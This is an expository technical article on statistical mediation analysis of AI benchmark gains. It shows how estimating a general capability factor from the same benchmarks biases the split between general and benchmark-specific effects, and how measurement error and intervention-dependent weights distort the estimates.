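# Mediation analysis of AI benchmark gains when the general capability factor is estimated from the same benchmarks

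## Benchmark gains, the general factor and mediation

Mediation analysis is a family of statistical methods for dividing the effect of a cause into the part that runs through an intermediate variable, called the mediator, and the part that does not. It developed in psychology and the health sciences. *Practical challenges in mediation analysis* (Schuler, Coffman and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a nutrition course meant to improve heart health by changing people's diets. A mediation analysis would estimate how much of any improvement came through better eating and how much through the course's other effects.

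The same question comes up for language models. When a developer changes the training and test scores rise, somebody has to judge whether the model became more capable in general or only better at those tests.

A benchmark is a fixed collection of questions or tasks with known answers, and a model's score is usually the percentage it gets right. GSM8K, for example, consists of school arithmetic word problems. An intervention, written T, is a change in training, such as a new data mixture or a fine-tuning stage (extra training on a narrower set of examples). Models that receive the intervention form one arm of the comparison (T = 1), and models that do not form the other (T = 0). If models are assigned to the arms at random, the difference between the arms' average scores on a benchmark is a fair estimate of the intervention's effect on that score.

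That difference could reflect several kinds of gain. Suppose a fine-tuning stage adds eight points on GSM8K. The models may reason better, in which case they should also do better on untested tasks. Or the fine-tuning data may have contained the GSM8K questions, and the models now recall the answers. Or the models may have had practice with the answer format. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) collects evidence that models memorize leaked questions and that trivial changes, like new names in an arithmetic problem, can shift scores drastically. Kearns points out that users care whether a system can do mathematics because that determines whether it can file their taxes.

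A gain confined to one benchmark can still be real. Fine-tuning on chemistry may teach real chemistry, and if only one benchmark in the set tests chemistry, the gain will show up only there. It should carry over to other chemistry problems but not to contract law. In what follows, "specific" means only that a gain does not come through general capability.

### The evidence for one dominant factor

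General capability is a useful idea only because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Factor analysis, which psychologists developed for human intelligence tests, describes this pattern by assuming that a few unobserved variables, called factors, underlie the scores. A general factor, written g, is a single factor assumed to explain the whole pattern. A benchmark's loading is the amount its score rises when g rises by one unit. When the scores and g are both scaled to have variance 1, the square of the loading is the fraction of that benchmark's variance that g accounts for.

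Early results were mixed. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, analyzed 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors. Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, started with 3,862 models from a public leaderboard, removed near-duplicates to leave 591, and compared their scores on 12 tests. Every pair of tests correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.73, compared with the usual 0.45 to 0.50 for human cognitive tests. The general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance, with an average loading of 0.81.

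However, a one-factor model did not fit their data well. It scored 0.814 on a fit index, below their target of at least 0.95. They got an acceptable fit only after adding a second, narrower factor for the knowledge and reading tests and allowing three pairs of very similar tests to correlate beyond what the factors explained.

A single dimension also explains most of the variance in scores for newer models and harder benchmarks. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analyzed 156 models on 10 current benchmarks. They kept a factor only if it explained more variance than factors extracted from random numbers would. Only one factor met this criterion, and it explained 75% of the total variance. Loadings ranged from 0.768 for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, to 0.943 for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level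 science questions. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analyzed 96 model configurations (each a model at one reasoning setting) that had scores on all 12 benchmarks in a July 2026 leaderboard snapshot. The first principal component, the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variance, explained 79.4% of the variance.

These percentages are not quite comparable, because a principal component also absorbs some of the variance specific to each benchmark, so its share is higher than a factor's would be on the same data. In each case, though, one dimension accounts for most, but not all, of the differences between models. When Zhu predicted a model's scores on four benchmarks of professional and multi-step work from its other scores, a single average explained 77% of the variance and three factors explained 81%. The three factors' advantage held for linear prediction methods but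 reversed with tree-based ones. The remaining structure matters for mediation analysis because a gain that runs through a narrower skill shared by three benchmarks will look like three separate specific gains if the mediation model includes only g.

The size of the general factor is clearer than what it consists of. Scores on the dominant factor correlate with the number of parameters in a model in Kearns's data (R² = 0.474) and with release date in Zhu's (R² = 0.505). The factor may therefore be a capability that larger and newer models have more of, or it may partly be a stand-in for size and date. All of these studies also compare models that many developers built over months or years, so a strong factor across those models does not prove that a particular fine-tuning stage works by changing it.

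Published capability indices already depend on the pattern. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, maintains the Epoch Capabilities Index, which according to Epoch AI's *Overview* combines 41 benchmarks into one "general capability" scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues laid out the approach in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). Under the current formula in Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a model's expected score depends on the gap between its capability and the benchmark's difficulty, multiplied by a slope for that benchmark:

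$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\text{slope} \times (\text{capability} - \text{difficulty})}}$$

The slope is roughly equivalent to a factor loading. A rise from 140 to 150 on the index goes with a rise from 39% to 59% on WeirdML, which has a shallow slope, and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI, which has a steep one. The fit uses only benchmark scores. Epoch AI warns that developers can optimize for certain benchmarks, which leads the index to overestimate some models. A rise in the index therefore does not by itself show that an intervention produced a general gain.

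### Splitting a gain in two

A small model makes the distinction exact. Write $g_i$ for the general factor of language model $i$, $T_i$ for whether it received the intervention, and $Y_{ij}$ for its score on benchmark $j$. Leaving out constant terms,

$$g_i = a\,T_i + u_i$$

$$Y_{ij} = \lambda_j\, g_i + d_j\, T_i + e_{ij}$$

In the first equation, $a$ is the amount by which the intervention raises the general factor, and the residual $u_i$ captures everything else that makes models differ in g. In the second, $\lambda_j$ is the loading of benchmark $j$ on g, $d_j$ is the intervention's effect on that benchmark's score that doesn't go through g, and $e_{ij}$ is the error.

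"Error" is a slightly misleading name because it covers both luck in a particular test run and any lasting strength or weakness of a model that only this benchmark measures. The tests in Ilić and Gignac's study had a median internal consistency of 0.97, where 1 means no random error, so most of the variation the general factor left unexplained was probably due to stable differences between models rather than luck.

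Putting the first equation into the second gives

$$Y_{ij} = (\lambda_j a + d_j)\,T_i + \lambda_j u_i + e_{ij}$$

The coefficient on $T_i$ is the total effect of the intervention on benchmark $j$. It has two parts. The general effect, $\lambda_j a$, passes through the general factor; the mediation literature calls it the indirect or mediated effect. The specific effect, $d_j$, is the remainder, which the same literature calls the direct effect. The share mediated is the general effect as a fraction of the total:

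$$\text{share mediated on benchmark } j = \frac{\lambda_j a}{\lambda_j a + d_j}$$

The share mediated is easy to interpret when both effects are positive, but it can mislead when they have opposite signs. Suppose fine-tuning improves general capability enough to add 0.4 to a benchmark score, but also teaches a long-winded style that lowers the score by 0.3. The total effect is 0.1 and the share mediated is 400%. If the style lowered the score by 0.4, the total effect would be zero and the share would be undefined, although the general effect would be unchanged. It is safer to look at the two effects before the share.

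### A running example

All the examples use four benchmarks, each with a loading of 0.8 on g and an error variance of 0.36. Within each arm, g has a variance of 1, so each score has a variance of 0.8² × 1 + 0.36 = 1 and every effect on a score is in standard deviations. The standard deviation of a test averaged about 20 percentage points in Ilić and Gignac's sample. At that spread, a gain of 0.4 would be about eight percentage points.

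The example is meant to be realistic in the strength of its factor. Any two of its benchmarks correlate at 0.64 within an arm, and g accounts for 64% of the variance of each, very near Ilić and Gignac's 65.6%. (The first principal component of the same four scores would take 73%, which shows how far the two measures can differ on identical data.)

The intervention has two versions. In the general case, it raises g by half a standard deviation and does nothing else, so each of the four scores goes up by 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. In the leaked-benchmark case, it does not change g, but its training data contain questions from benchmark 1, so the score on that benchmark goes up by 0.4.

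| | General case | Leaked-benchmark case |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the intervention on g (a) | 0.5 | 0 |
| Specific effect on benchmark 1 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Specific effect on benchmarks 2, 3 and 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Total gain on benchmark 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Total gain on each of benchmarks 2, 3 and 4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| True share mediated on benchmark 1 | 100% | 0% |

The two cases look the same on benchmark 1 alone. A sound method should report a share mediated of 100% for that benchmark in the general case and 0% in the leaked-benchmark case.

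### The two-regression procedure

The standard way to estimate the two effects comes from a 1986 article by the psychologists Reuben Baron and David Kenny, which has been cited nearly 125,000 times, according to Schuler and colleagues. We assume for now that the analyst can observe g.

The first regression predicts g from T, and its coefficient on T estimates $a$. The second predicts the benchmark score from T and g together. Its coefficient on g estimates the loading $\lambda_j$, and its coefficient on T estimates the specific effect $d_j$. Multiplying the estimates of $a$ and $\lambda_j$ gives the general effect. Regressing the score on T alone gives the total effect. With ordinary least squares on the same models, the total effect equals the sum of the general and specific effects, so this regression only checks the arithmetic.

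The second regression separates the gain that comes through general capability from the gain that does not. T is constant within each arm, so the relation between g and the score within an arm shows how much the score changes per unit of general capability, regardless of what the intervention did. The coefficient on T is then the difference in score between treated and untreated models of equal general capability. If the treated models still score higher, the intervention must have raised their scores by some route other than general capability.

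The procedure gives the right answers for benchmark 1 in the running example when each arm has many models. In the general case, the first regression returns 0.5, and the second returns 0.8 for g and 0 for T, so the general effect is 0.4 and the share mediated is 100%. In the leaked-benchmark case, the first regression returns 0, and the second returns 0.8 for g and 0.4 for T, so the share mediated is 0%.

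### What a causal reading assumes

*Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects* (Imai, Keele and Yamamoto, 2010) sets out what must be true for regression coefficients, which describe associations, to support the causal claim that part of a gain came through the general factor, g. It defines the mediated effect as the difference between a model's score after the intervention and the score it would have had if it had received the intervention but its g had stayed where it would have been without it. No one can observe the second score, so the analyst has to infer it from other models, and the quality of that inference depends on how comparable those models are.

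Their main assumption carries the name sequential ignorability, and it has two halves:

- Among models with the same recorded background (size, release date, developer and so on), the intervention is as good as randomly assigned.
- Among models with the same background and in the same arm, the level of g is also as good as randomly assigned, so that models with high g and models with low g do not differ in anything else that affects the benchmark score.

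Imai and colleagues prove that if both halves hold and the linear equations above are correct, the product of the two coefficients is the average mediated effect.

Randomly assigning the intervention to models secures the first half of the assumption but not the second, because randomizing T does not randomize g. Imai and colleagues illustrate this problem with a study in which researchers randomly assigned 136 students to watch one of two news reports about a Ku Klux Klan rally. The hypothesis was that the reports changed the students' tolerance of the rally by changing how much they cared about free speech and public order. The researchers could randomize the reports but not these attitudes, and a student's political ideology might well shape both the attitudes and the tolerance.

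For language models, release date could play the part of ideology. Newer models tend to have higher g, and their training data had more time to pick up benchmark questions from the internet. Suppose that, within each arm of the general case, release date correlates with g at 0.7 (roughly what Zhu's R² implies), and that each standard deviation of recency adds 0.2 to the score on benchmark 1 through leaked questions. The second regression then gives g credit for some of the leakage. Its coefficient on g comes out at 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.94 in place of 0.8, the estimated general effect is 0.47 in place of 0.40, and the specific effect is −0.07 when the truth is zero. The assignment of T was perfectly random throughout. (In the leaked-benchmark case the same flaw does no harm to the general effect, because the inflated coefficient gets multiplied by zero.)

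An analyst who has recorded release dates can correct for this by adding them to both regressions. This correction does not work for confounders that nobody recorded or, without further assumptions, for those that the intervention changes. For example, a fine-tuning stage might lengthen the reasoning that models write before they answer, and longer reasoning might raise g while pushing some answers past one benchmark's length limit. Sequential ignorability assumes that no such variables exist, and controlling for them does not restore it. The data cannot directly test this assumption, even in a randomized experiment. Imai and colleagues therefore recommend a sensitivity analysis, which calculates how far the estimate would move under hidden confounding of a given strength.

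The linear equations also assume that a one-unit increase in g changes the score by the same amount in treated and untreated models. If the intervention alters that amount, the general effect differs between the two groups, and the second regression needs an extra term for T multiplied by g. The equations further assume that the relation between g and the score is a straight line. Epoch AI's formula is S-shaped because scores cannot go below 0% or above 100%, so a straight line approximates it fairly well in the middle of a benchmark's range but poorly near either end.

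The running example assumes all of this. Its loadings are the same in both arms, its relations are linear, and no hidden variable connects g to the errors. An analyst who could observe g directly for each model would need only the two regressions and enough models. In practice, the analyst has to substitute a factor score for g. This is a number computed from benchmark scores, such as their first principal component, and those scores usually include benchmark 1.

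## When a benchmark helps build the factor that explains it

One such factor score is the "G-score" in Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), which covers 19 language models and five benchmarks, including GSM8K. Krakauer rescaled each benchmark to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, found the first principal component, and used its weights to compute a weighted sum of each model's rescaled scores. The weights were almost equal, between 0.44 and 0.46. He wanted to follow models over time and did no mediation analysis, but an analyst could use a score like his in the two-regression procedure.

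The factor score of model $i$ is $F_i = \sum_j w_j Y_{ij}$, where $w_j$ is the weight of benchmark $j$. The regressions are the same as before, with $F$ in place of $g$. The first gives $\hat a$, the rise in the factor score. The second gives $\hat b_j$, the coefficient on $F$, and $\hat d_j$, the estimated specific effect. The estimated general effect is $\hat b_j \hat a$. Each benchmark is now the outcome of its own second regression and also part of $F$, one of the predictors in that regression.

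### Why the specific effects cancel

The coefficient on T compares treated and untreated models that have the same factor score. If the weights are equal, models with the same factor score also have the same average over all the benchmarks. So if the treated models do better than the untreated ones on benchmark 1, they must do worse on at least one other. The estimated specific effects therefore sum to zero across the benchmarks, whatever the intervention did.

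The proof takes a few lines. A least-squares coefficient is a sum of the outcomes, each times a multiplier that depends only on the predictors. For the coefficient on T,

$$\hat d_j = \sum_i h_i\, Y_{ij}$$

The predictors are the same for every benchmark, so the multipliers $h_i$ are too. Weighting the estimates by $w_j$ and adding them up gives

$$\sum_j w_j \hat d_j = \sum_i h_i \sum_j w_j Y_{ij} = \sum_i h_i F_i$$

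The last expression is the coefficient on T in a regression of F on T and F itself. F predicts itself perfectly, so in that regression F gets a coefficient of 1 and T gets a coefficient of 0. Therefore

$$\sum_j w_j \hat d_j = 0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_j w_j \hat b_j = 1$$

Applying the same argument to the coefficient on F gives the second equation. It implies that the weighted sum of the estimated general effects is $\hat a$, the entire rise in the factor score. The share mediated across all the benchmarks together is therefore 100%, provided the factor score moves at all. The proof does not depend on any fact about the intervention or the models, or on the existence of a general factor.

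Econometricians call this an adding-up result. Giles (2013) starts with two outcomes that always sum to one. If both are regressed on the same predictor, the slopes sum to exactly zero and the intercepts to exactly one. He then extends the result to any number of outcomes whose sum is a linear combination of the predictors. Here the weighted sum of the outcomes is F, which is itself one of the predictors.

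The result is exact in every sample, so it holds however many models are collected and even if the intervention is assigned at random. It also holds with release date or other controls, as long as every benchmark's regression uses the same controls and covers the same models. It can fail when the equations are not linear. Edgerton (1996), in *When Do Estimated Demand Systems Automatically Satisfy Adding Up?*, shows that some nonlinear models of consumer spending allow adding up without guaranteeing it. The Epoch Capabilities Index comes from an S-shaped formula and is not a weighted sum of scores, so the specific effects would not cancel exactly if an analyst used it as F. But the index still contains the benchmarks it would be explaining, so outcome and predictor still overlap.

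A result that holds automatically cannot count as evidence. The economist Quirino Paris points out that when researchers express spending on each good as a share of total spending, the shares add up by construction, so they can't use the shares to test whether the adding-up condition is true. Similarly, finding that specific effects average out to zero across a set of benchmarks is not evidence, because that result also holds by construction.

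### What the analyst finds in the two cases

In the running example, the four benchmarks are interchangeable, so each gets a weight of 1/4 and F is their average. Within an arm, each benchmark's covariance with F is 0.73 and the variance of F is also 0.73, so the slope $\hat b_j$ is 1 for every benchmark.

In the leaked-benchmark case, the gain of 0.4 on benchmark 1 raises the average by 0.1. Because the slope is 1, the analyst concludes that the intervention had a general effect of 0.1 on every benchmark. This accounts for 25% of the gain on benchmark 1 and leaves a specific effect of 0.3. Benchmarks 2, 3 and 4 did not change, so the analyst infers that a specific loss of 0.1 offset the supposed general gain on each. In fact, the intervention had no general effect and caused no losses.

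In the general case, every benchmark and the average rise by 0.4. The analyst finds a general effect of 0.4 and a specific effect of zero on each benchmark, so the share mediated is 100%. This is correct, but the analyst would also get 100% if the intervention had not changed g and had leaked questions from all four benchmarks equally. The table shows how the estimates change as the leak affects more benchmarks. In every row, the leak adds 0.4 to each affected benchmark, and the true share mediated is 0%.

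| Benchmarks leaked | Estimated general effect on each benchmark | Estimated specific effect, leaked benchmarks | Estimated specific effect, clean benchmarks | Estimated share mediated, leaked benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.1 | 25% |
| 2 of 4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 50% |
| 3 of 4 | 0.3 | 0.1 | −0.3 | 75% |
| 4 of 4 | 0.4 | 0 | (none left) | 100% |

The third row is probably the most misleading. A developer reading it would conclude that the intervention was mostly a general improvement that hurt performance on one benchmark, when that benchmark is the only one with an accurate score.

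Using more benchmarks reduces the error on each one but doesn't remove it. If the leak affects one benchmark out of 12, the estimated share mediated on that benchmark falls to about 8%, which is much closer to the truth. The false loss on each clean benchmark shrinks to 0.03, but the 11 losses add up to 0.37, compared with 0.3 with four benchmarks. Testing more models doesn't help, because it makes the false losses more statistically significant.

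When the loadings are equal, the procedure still recovers the differences between the benchmarks' specific effects. In the first row, the estimated specific effect on benchmark 1 exceeds that on benchmark 2 by 0.3 − (−0.1) = 0.4, which is the true difference. The procedure does not recover the effects' common level, because it sets their weighted average to zero.

### False losses in other fields

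Researchers who study questionnaires have found the same false losses. They look for differential item functioning, where people in two groups with the same level of a trait answer a question differently. Since the level of the trait is unobserved, many methods compare people who have the same total score. Andrich and Hagquist (2012), in *Real and Artificial Differential Item Functioning*, pointed out that a real difference on one question then creates artificial differences, in the opposite direction, on the others. Among people with the same total, a group that scores higher on one question has to score lower on the rest.

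Hagquist and Andrich (2017), in *Recent advances in analysis of differential item functioning in health research*, give an example of this from a survey that asked 11,068 Swedish ninth-graders about eight health problems. A first analysis found that boys and girls with the same overall level of problems answered five of the questions differently. Girls reported more stomach ache, low mood and headache than expected, while boys reported more backache and trouble sleeping.

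The researchers then split the question with the largest difference, stomach ache, into two separate questions, one for each sex, so that it could no longer distort the comparison on the other seven. They repeated this with the largest remaining difference until none was left. By the end they had split four questions, and girls reported more problems on all four. The apparent excess of backache and trouble sleeping among boys had disappeared without any adjustment to those two questions, and the analysis now showed a difference in irritability that it had first missed. The estimated overall gap between the sexes had also shrunk by 38%, so the real differences had been distorting the total as well as the other questions.

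In the leaked-benchmark case, benchmarks 2, 3 and 4 are like the questions about backache and sleep. But the Swedish result depends on the researchers' decision to treat the largest difference as the real one. Hagquist and Andrich advise using outside information before splitting a question.

Brain imaging has a parallel problem with measured averages. Researchers often divide the signal at each point in the brain by the whole-brain average to remove scanner drift and other nuisances. This works only if the experiment does not change the average. Junghöfer, Schupp and colleagues (2005), in *Neuroimaging of emotion*, scanned 21 people as they looked at emotional and neutral pictures. Highly arousing pictures activated so much of the brain that the average rose. After the correction, the real activations looked weaker, and apparent deactivations appeared where the uncorrected data had none.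 Mildly arousing pictures did not change the average, and the correction made little difference for them.

*The perils of global signal regression for group comparisons* (Gotts, Saad and colleagues, 2013) describes a simulation that is even closer to the mediation problem, because it removes the average by regression. Two simulated groups differed only in the correlation between two patches of the brain. After the regression, they differed significantly at every location. When Gotts and colleagues applied the same regression to scans of people with and without autism, it reversed the direction of the group differences that other methods had found.

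### Correlating a part with the whole

About 12% of the slope of 1 in the running example comes from benchmark 1's own error rather than from general capability. The covariance between benchmark 1 and the average is 0.73, of which shared dependence on g contributes 0.64. The other 0.09 arises because the average includes a quarter of benchmark 1's error, which has a variance of 0.36, and 0.36 / 4 = 0.09.

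Test designers call this part-whole inflation. According to Shimizu (2011), in *Item Analysis Using the Correlations between Items and Latent Variable*, Richardson proposed in 1936 that the correlation between a question and the total test score could estimate the question's loading. In 1953 Guilford published a formula that corrects this correlation to give the question's correlation with the sum of the remaining questions. Henrysson (1963) also addressed the problem in *Correction of item-total correlations in item analysis*.

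In the running example, benchmark 1 correlates with g at 0.80. It correlates with the average of all four benchmarks at 0.85, which is too high because that average includes benchmark 1 itself. Its correlation with the average of the other three is 0.73, which is too low because three benchmarks measure g imperfectly.

The inflation is larger when there are fewer benchmarks. According to *Part-whole inflation*, in the manual for the test-scoring program Lertap, the effect is minimal in long tests but can be noticeable in tests of around 30 questions or fewer. In a mediation analysis, each benchmark counts as one question, however many questions it contains, and most analyses of the general factor have used far fewer than 30 benchmarks.

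Suppose the four benchmarks were uncorrelated, so that no general factor existed. Each would still correlate at 0.5 with the average of the four, and the slope on the average would still be 1, because the covariance and the variance would both be 0.25. An analyst who studied a leak of 0.4 on benchmark 1 would therefore wrongly attribute a quarter of the gain to a general factor. The estimates would be the same as before: a general effect of 0.1, a specific effect of 0.3, and losses of 0.1 on each of the other three benchmarks.

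Neuroscientists also ran an analysis on data known to contain no effect, which exposed a similar mistake in their field. In the 2009 article *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues call an analysis "circular" if its assumptions distort its results. In the most common form, researchers select part of a data set because it shows some effect and then measure the effect in the same data.

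In one demonstration, they tried to tell from brain scans which kind of object a person was viewing and which of two judgments the person was making about it. When they used all the data to pick the most responsive points in the brain, their method identified both the object and the judgment more than 90% of the time, but it did equally well on random numbers. When they picked the points from separate data, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real scans, it fell to about 75% for the object and to chance for the judgment, so the finding about the object was real but the one about the judgment was an artifact.

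Kriegeskorte and colleagues found at least one analysis with this flaw in 57 of 134 brain-imaging papers that five leading journals published in 2008. They did not conclude that the 57 papers were wrong, since the distortion may often have been small or beside the main point. They also treat weighting as a gradual form of selection, so their argument covers factor scores. They call an analysis completely circular when its assumptions alone determine the result. The total share mediated across all the benchmarks is circular in this sense. The estimate for any single benchmark is distorted but still depends on the data.

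### When the intervention changes the weights

So far the weights have been 1/4 each, and the intervention had no influence on them. That is no longer true if the analyst puts both arms into one data set and takes the first principal component. Principal components come from the covariances between scores, and a difference between the arms adds to those covariances. If a fraction $p$ of the models received the intervention, and its total effects on benchmarks $j$ and $k$ are $\tau_j$ and $\tau_k$, then

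$$\text{pooled covariance} = \text{covariance within arms} + p(1-p)\,\tau_j \tau_k$$

Suppose the intervention does not change g but adds 2 to scores on benchmarks 1 and 2, and half of the models receive it. The extra term is 0.5 × 0.5 × 2 × 2 = 1 for those two benchmarks. Their variances rise from 1 to 2, and the covariance between them rises from 0.64 to 1.64. The other entries in the covariance matrix stay the same. The first principal component is the direction of largest variance, so it now gives the first two benchmarks 2.05 times the weight of benchmarks 3 and 4.

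The tilt makes the false general effect larger. With equal weights, the analyst would attribute 50% of the gain on benchmarks 1 and 2 to general capability, as in the second row of the table. With the tilted weights, the figure is 69%, and the false loss on each of the other two benchmarks grows from 1 to 1.27. If the intervention's effect were larger, the weights on benchmarks 3 and 4 would shrink towards zero and the estimated share would approach 100%, so a purely specific intervention would look purely general because of its strength.

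The tilt also depends on the proportion of treated models in the data. If only one model in ten received the intervention, benchmarks 1 and 2 would get 1.3 times the weight of the others. Rescaling the scores first, as Krakauer did, gives them nearly equal weights, with benchmarks 1 and 2 only 10% ahead. But the intervention inflated the pooled standard deviation of those two benchmarks from 1 to 1.41, and rescaling divides their scores by it. In the original units they therefore get less weight than the others, and the estimated share falls to 43%, although the true share is zero in all these cases.

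An effect of 2 standard deviations is very large, roughly 40 percentage points at the spread in Ilić and Gignac's sample. In the leaked-benchmark case, where the effect is 0.4, pooling the arms raises the weight of benchmark 1 by less than 2%. For interventions of ordinary size, the cancelling of specific effects is a more serious problem than the tilt. The tilt matters most when the arms are far apart, such as when an analyst compares models before and after a major change in training. Krakauer notes that mixing early models, which are bad at everything, with late models, which are good at everything, similarly inflates the correlations between benchmarks.

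Kriegeskorte and colleagues simulated a close analogue of the tilt. They created a brain region that responded equally to two conditions, A and B, and did not respond to a third, D. They then defined the region as the points that responded more to A than to D, which favoured points where noise had raised the response to A. When they compared A with B in the same data, they found a significant difference in 20 of 100 simulations, whereas a valid test would have found one in about 5 of the 100.

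Egami, Fong and colleagues (2018), in *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts*, explain why a measure built from an experiment's results causes problems even without noise. They consider studies in which researchers sort people's written answers into topics and estimate how a treatment changes those topics. In their example, each of four people writes about one topic if treated and another if not. The answers the researcher sees, and therefore the categories the researcher creates, depend on who gets the treatment.

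Causal methods normally assume that one person's outcome does not depend on whether someone else received the treatment. This assumption fails here because another person's treatment can change the categories the researcher uses for everyone. Similarly, moving one language model from the untreated arm to the treated arm changes the principal component's weights, and therefore every other model's factor score.

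The tilt also changes what the factor score means. In *Interpretational Confounding of Unobserved Variables in Structural Equation Models*, Burt (1976) gave the name "interpretational confounding" to cases where an unobserved variable takes on a different meaning in the data from the one the researcher assigned it beforehand. In an example from *Studying Socioeconomic Status*, researchers might think of socioeconomic status as a combination of income, education, occupational prestige and wealth, and want to know how it affects depression and helpfulness towards others. One way of fitting such a model estimates status as whatever depression and helpfulness have in common, so the outcomes determine what the variable labelled "socioeconomic status" measures.

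The meaning of "general capability" similarly depends on the intervention when the intervention helps set the factor's weights. In a study of a large mathematics intervention, the factor score would lean towards mathematics benchmarks, and in a study of a large coding intervention, towards coding benchmarks. Both studies might find that most of the gain was general, but they would be using "general" for two different variables. A developer could not learn from either result whether the models had improved at anything other than the targeted skill.

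This part of the problem is easy to fix. Egami and colleagues recommend either fixing the measure in advance or learning it from half of the sample and estimating effects in the other half. An analyst of benchmark scores can subtract each arm's average from that arm's scores before computing the component, or compute the component from untreated models only. The second option is safer if the intervention might also change how the benchmarks correlate among treated models. In the example with two affected benchmarks, either option restores the equal weights.

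With those weights, the estimated share on benchmarks 1 and 2 drops from 69% to 50% and stays there. Specific effects cancel with any set of weights, including weights from a different sample of models, as long as the score includes the benchmark it is used to explain.

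## How measurement error understates the general effect

Leaving benchmark 1 out of the factor score removes the upward bias from their shared error, but a downward bias remains. Suppose the analyst explains the gain on benchmark 1 with a factor score that averages only benchmarks 2, 3 and 4. Two models with equal g can still differ on that average, because one scored higher by chance or happens to be good at benchmark 3. These differences don't help predict the gain on benchmark 1, so they weaken its relation to the factor score and make the estimated slope too low.

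Measurement error shrinks the estimated general effect, which is called attenuation. According to *The Underappreciated Effects of Unreliability on Multiple Regression and Mediation*, the original proof that unreliable measurement weakens correlations was given in 1904 by Charles Spearman, who introduced the general factor of intelligence. In a mediation analysis, the lost part of the general effect is counted as part of the specific effect.

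### Where the missing part goes

Write the factor score as $F_i = c\,g_i + m_i$, where $c$ is the average loading of the benchmarks in F and $m_i$ is the average of their errors. Assume that $m_i$ is independent of g, of the intervention and of the error in the benchmark to be explained, and that the intervention has no specific effect on the benchmarks in F. The reliability of F within an arm is the fraction of its variance that comes from g:

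$$r = \frac{c^2\,\text{Var}(u)}{c^2\,\text{Var}(u) + \text{Var}(m)}$$

Here $\text{Var}(u)$ is the variance of g among models in the same arm. The first regression is unaffected by the error, apart from sampling noise, and gives the rise in F as $ca$. In the second regression, the slope on F is the covariance of F with the benchmark within arms, divided by the variance of F within arms:

$$\hat b_j = \frac{\lambda_j\, c\,\text{Var}(u)}{c^2\,\text{Var}(u) + \text{Var}(m)} = \frac{r\,\lambda_j}{c}$$

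Multiplying the two gives the estimated general effect. The total effect comes from a regression that does not use F, so it stays correct, and the specific effect has to absorb the difference:

$$\text{estimated general effect} = r\,\lambda_j a \qquad\qquad \text{estimated specific effect} = d_j + (1-r)\,\lambda_j a$$

In the running example, the average of benchmarks 2, 3 and 4 has a variance of 0.64 from g and 0.36 / 3 = 0.12 from error, so r = 0.64 / 0.76 = 0.84. When the intervention raises only g, F rises by 0.4 and the slope is 0.84. The analyst therefore reports a general effect of 0.4 × 0.84 = 0.34 and a specific effect of 0.06 on benchmark 1, although the intervention had no specific effect. In the leaked-benchmark case, F does not rise, so there is no general effect to understate, and the analyst correctly reports a general effect of 0 and a specific effect of 0.4.

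The error in benchmark 1's own score does not enter these formulas. It makes the estimates less precise without pushing them in either direction.

Hayes and Lunney give the same result for clinical trials in *Consequences of and Remedies for Unaccounted-for Random Measurement Error in Mediation Analysis*. They note that measurement error can make a specific effect appear where none exists, hide a real one or reverse its sign. A sign reversal is easy to produce here. If the intervention in the general case also lowered benchmark 1 by 0.05 by giving the model a bad habit, the analyst would find a specific gain of 0.01.

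Their formula starts from the overall reliability $\rho$ of the mediator, computed across both arms together, and from $R^2$, the fraction of its variance that lies between the arms:

$$r = \frac{\rho - R^2}{1 - R^2}$$

The conversion matters because the intervention raises overall reliability by adding variance between arms, while the slope on F depends on how well F ranks models within each arm. With half of the models treated, overall reliability in the general case is 0.85. If the intervention raised g by 2 standard deviations instead of 0.5, overall reliability would be 0.91 with the same benchmarks and errors. The formula gives a within-arm reliability of 0.84 in both cases.

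### Why a leaderboard's reliability can mislead

Averaging more benchmarks cancels more of the error. With $k$ benchmarks like those in the example, the reliability of their average is 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.36/k), which gives 0.64 for one benchmark, 0.84 for three and 0.95 for ten. An analyst with ten good benchmarks might reasonably conclude that the problem is minor.

Those figures assume that g has a variance of 1 within each arm, which is plausible for a leaderboard that mixes small and large models from several years. But an experiment on training usually compares models that started out the same. If they are all fine-tunes of one base model, g might have a variance of only 0.1 among them. If the errors stay as large as before, the variance in F that comes from g falls to a tenth of what it was, and noise makes up a larger share of the total.

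| Benchmarks in F | Reliability, varied models | General effect found (true value 0.4) | Reliability, fine-tunes of one base model | General effect found (true value 0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 0.84 | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.38 | 0.64 | 0.26 |

With three benchmarks, the analyst would now attribute about two thirds of a purely general gain to specific effects. They would need 30 benchmarks to get back to a reliability of 0.84.

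The assumption that errors stay the same is probably too pessimistic, because fine-tunes of the same base model should share many of the lasting strengths and weaknesses that make up most of the error. If luck accounts for only 0.03 of the 0.36, as Ilić and Gignac's internal consistency of 0.97 suggests, and the lasting part shrinks to a tenth along with g, three benchmarks have a reliability of 0.75. The reliability for a real family therefore depends on how much fine-tuning creates new strengths and weaknesses specific to single benchmarks.

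Some evidence suggests that it creates quite a few. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) ranked 13 models by how often they gave unsafe answers, under a range of benchmarks and scoring methods. The three models with the least stable ranks were all fine-tunes for finance or medicine, and one moved across 9 of the 13 positions. This is suggestive at best, because all three ranked near the middle, where models change places more easily than at the extremes, and the benchmarks measured safety rather than capability.

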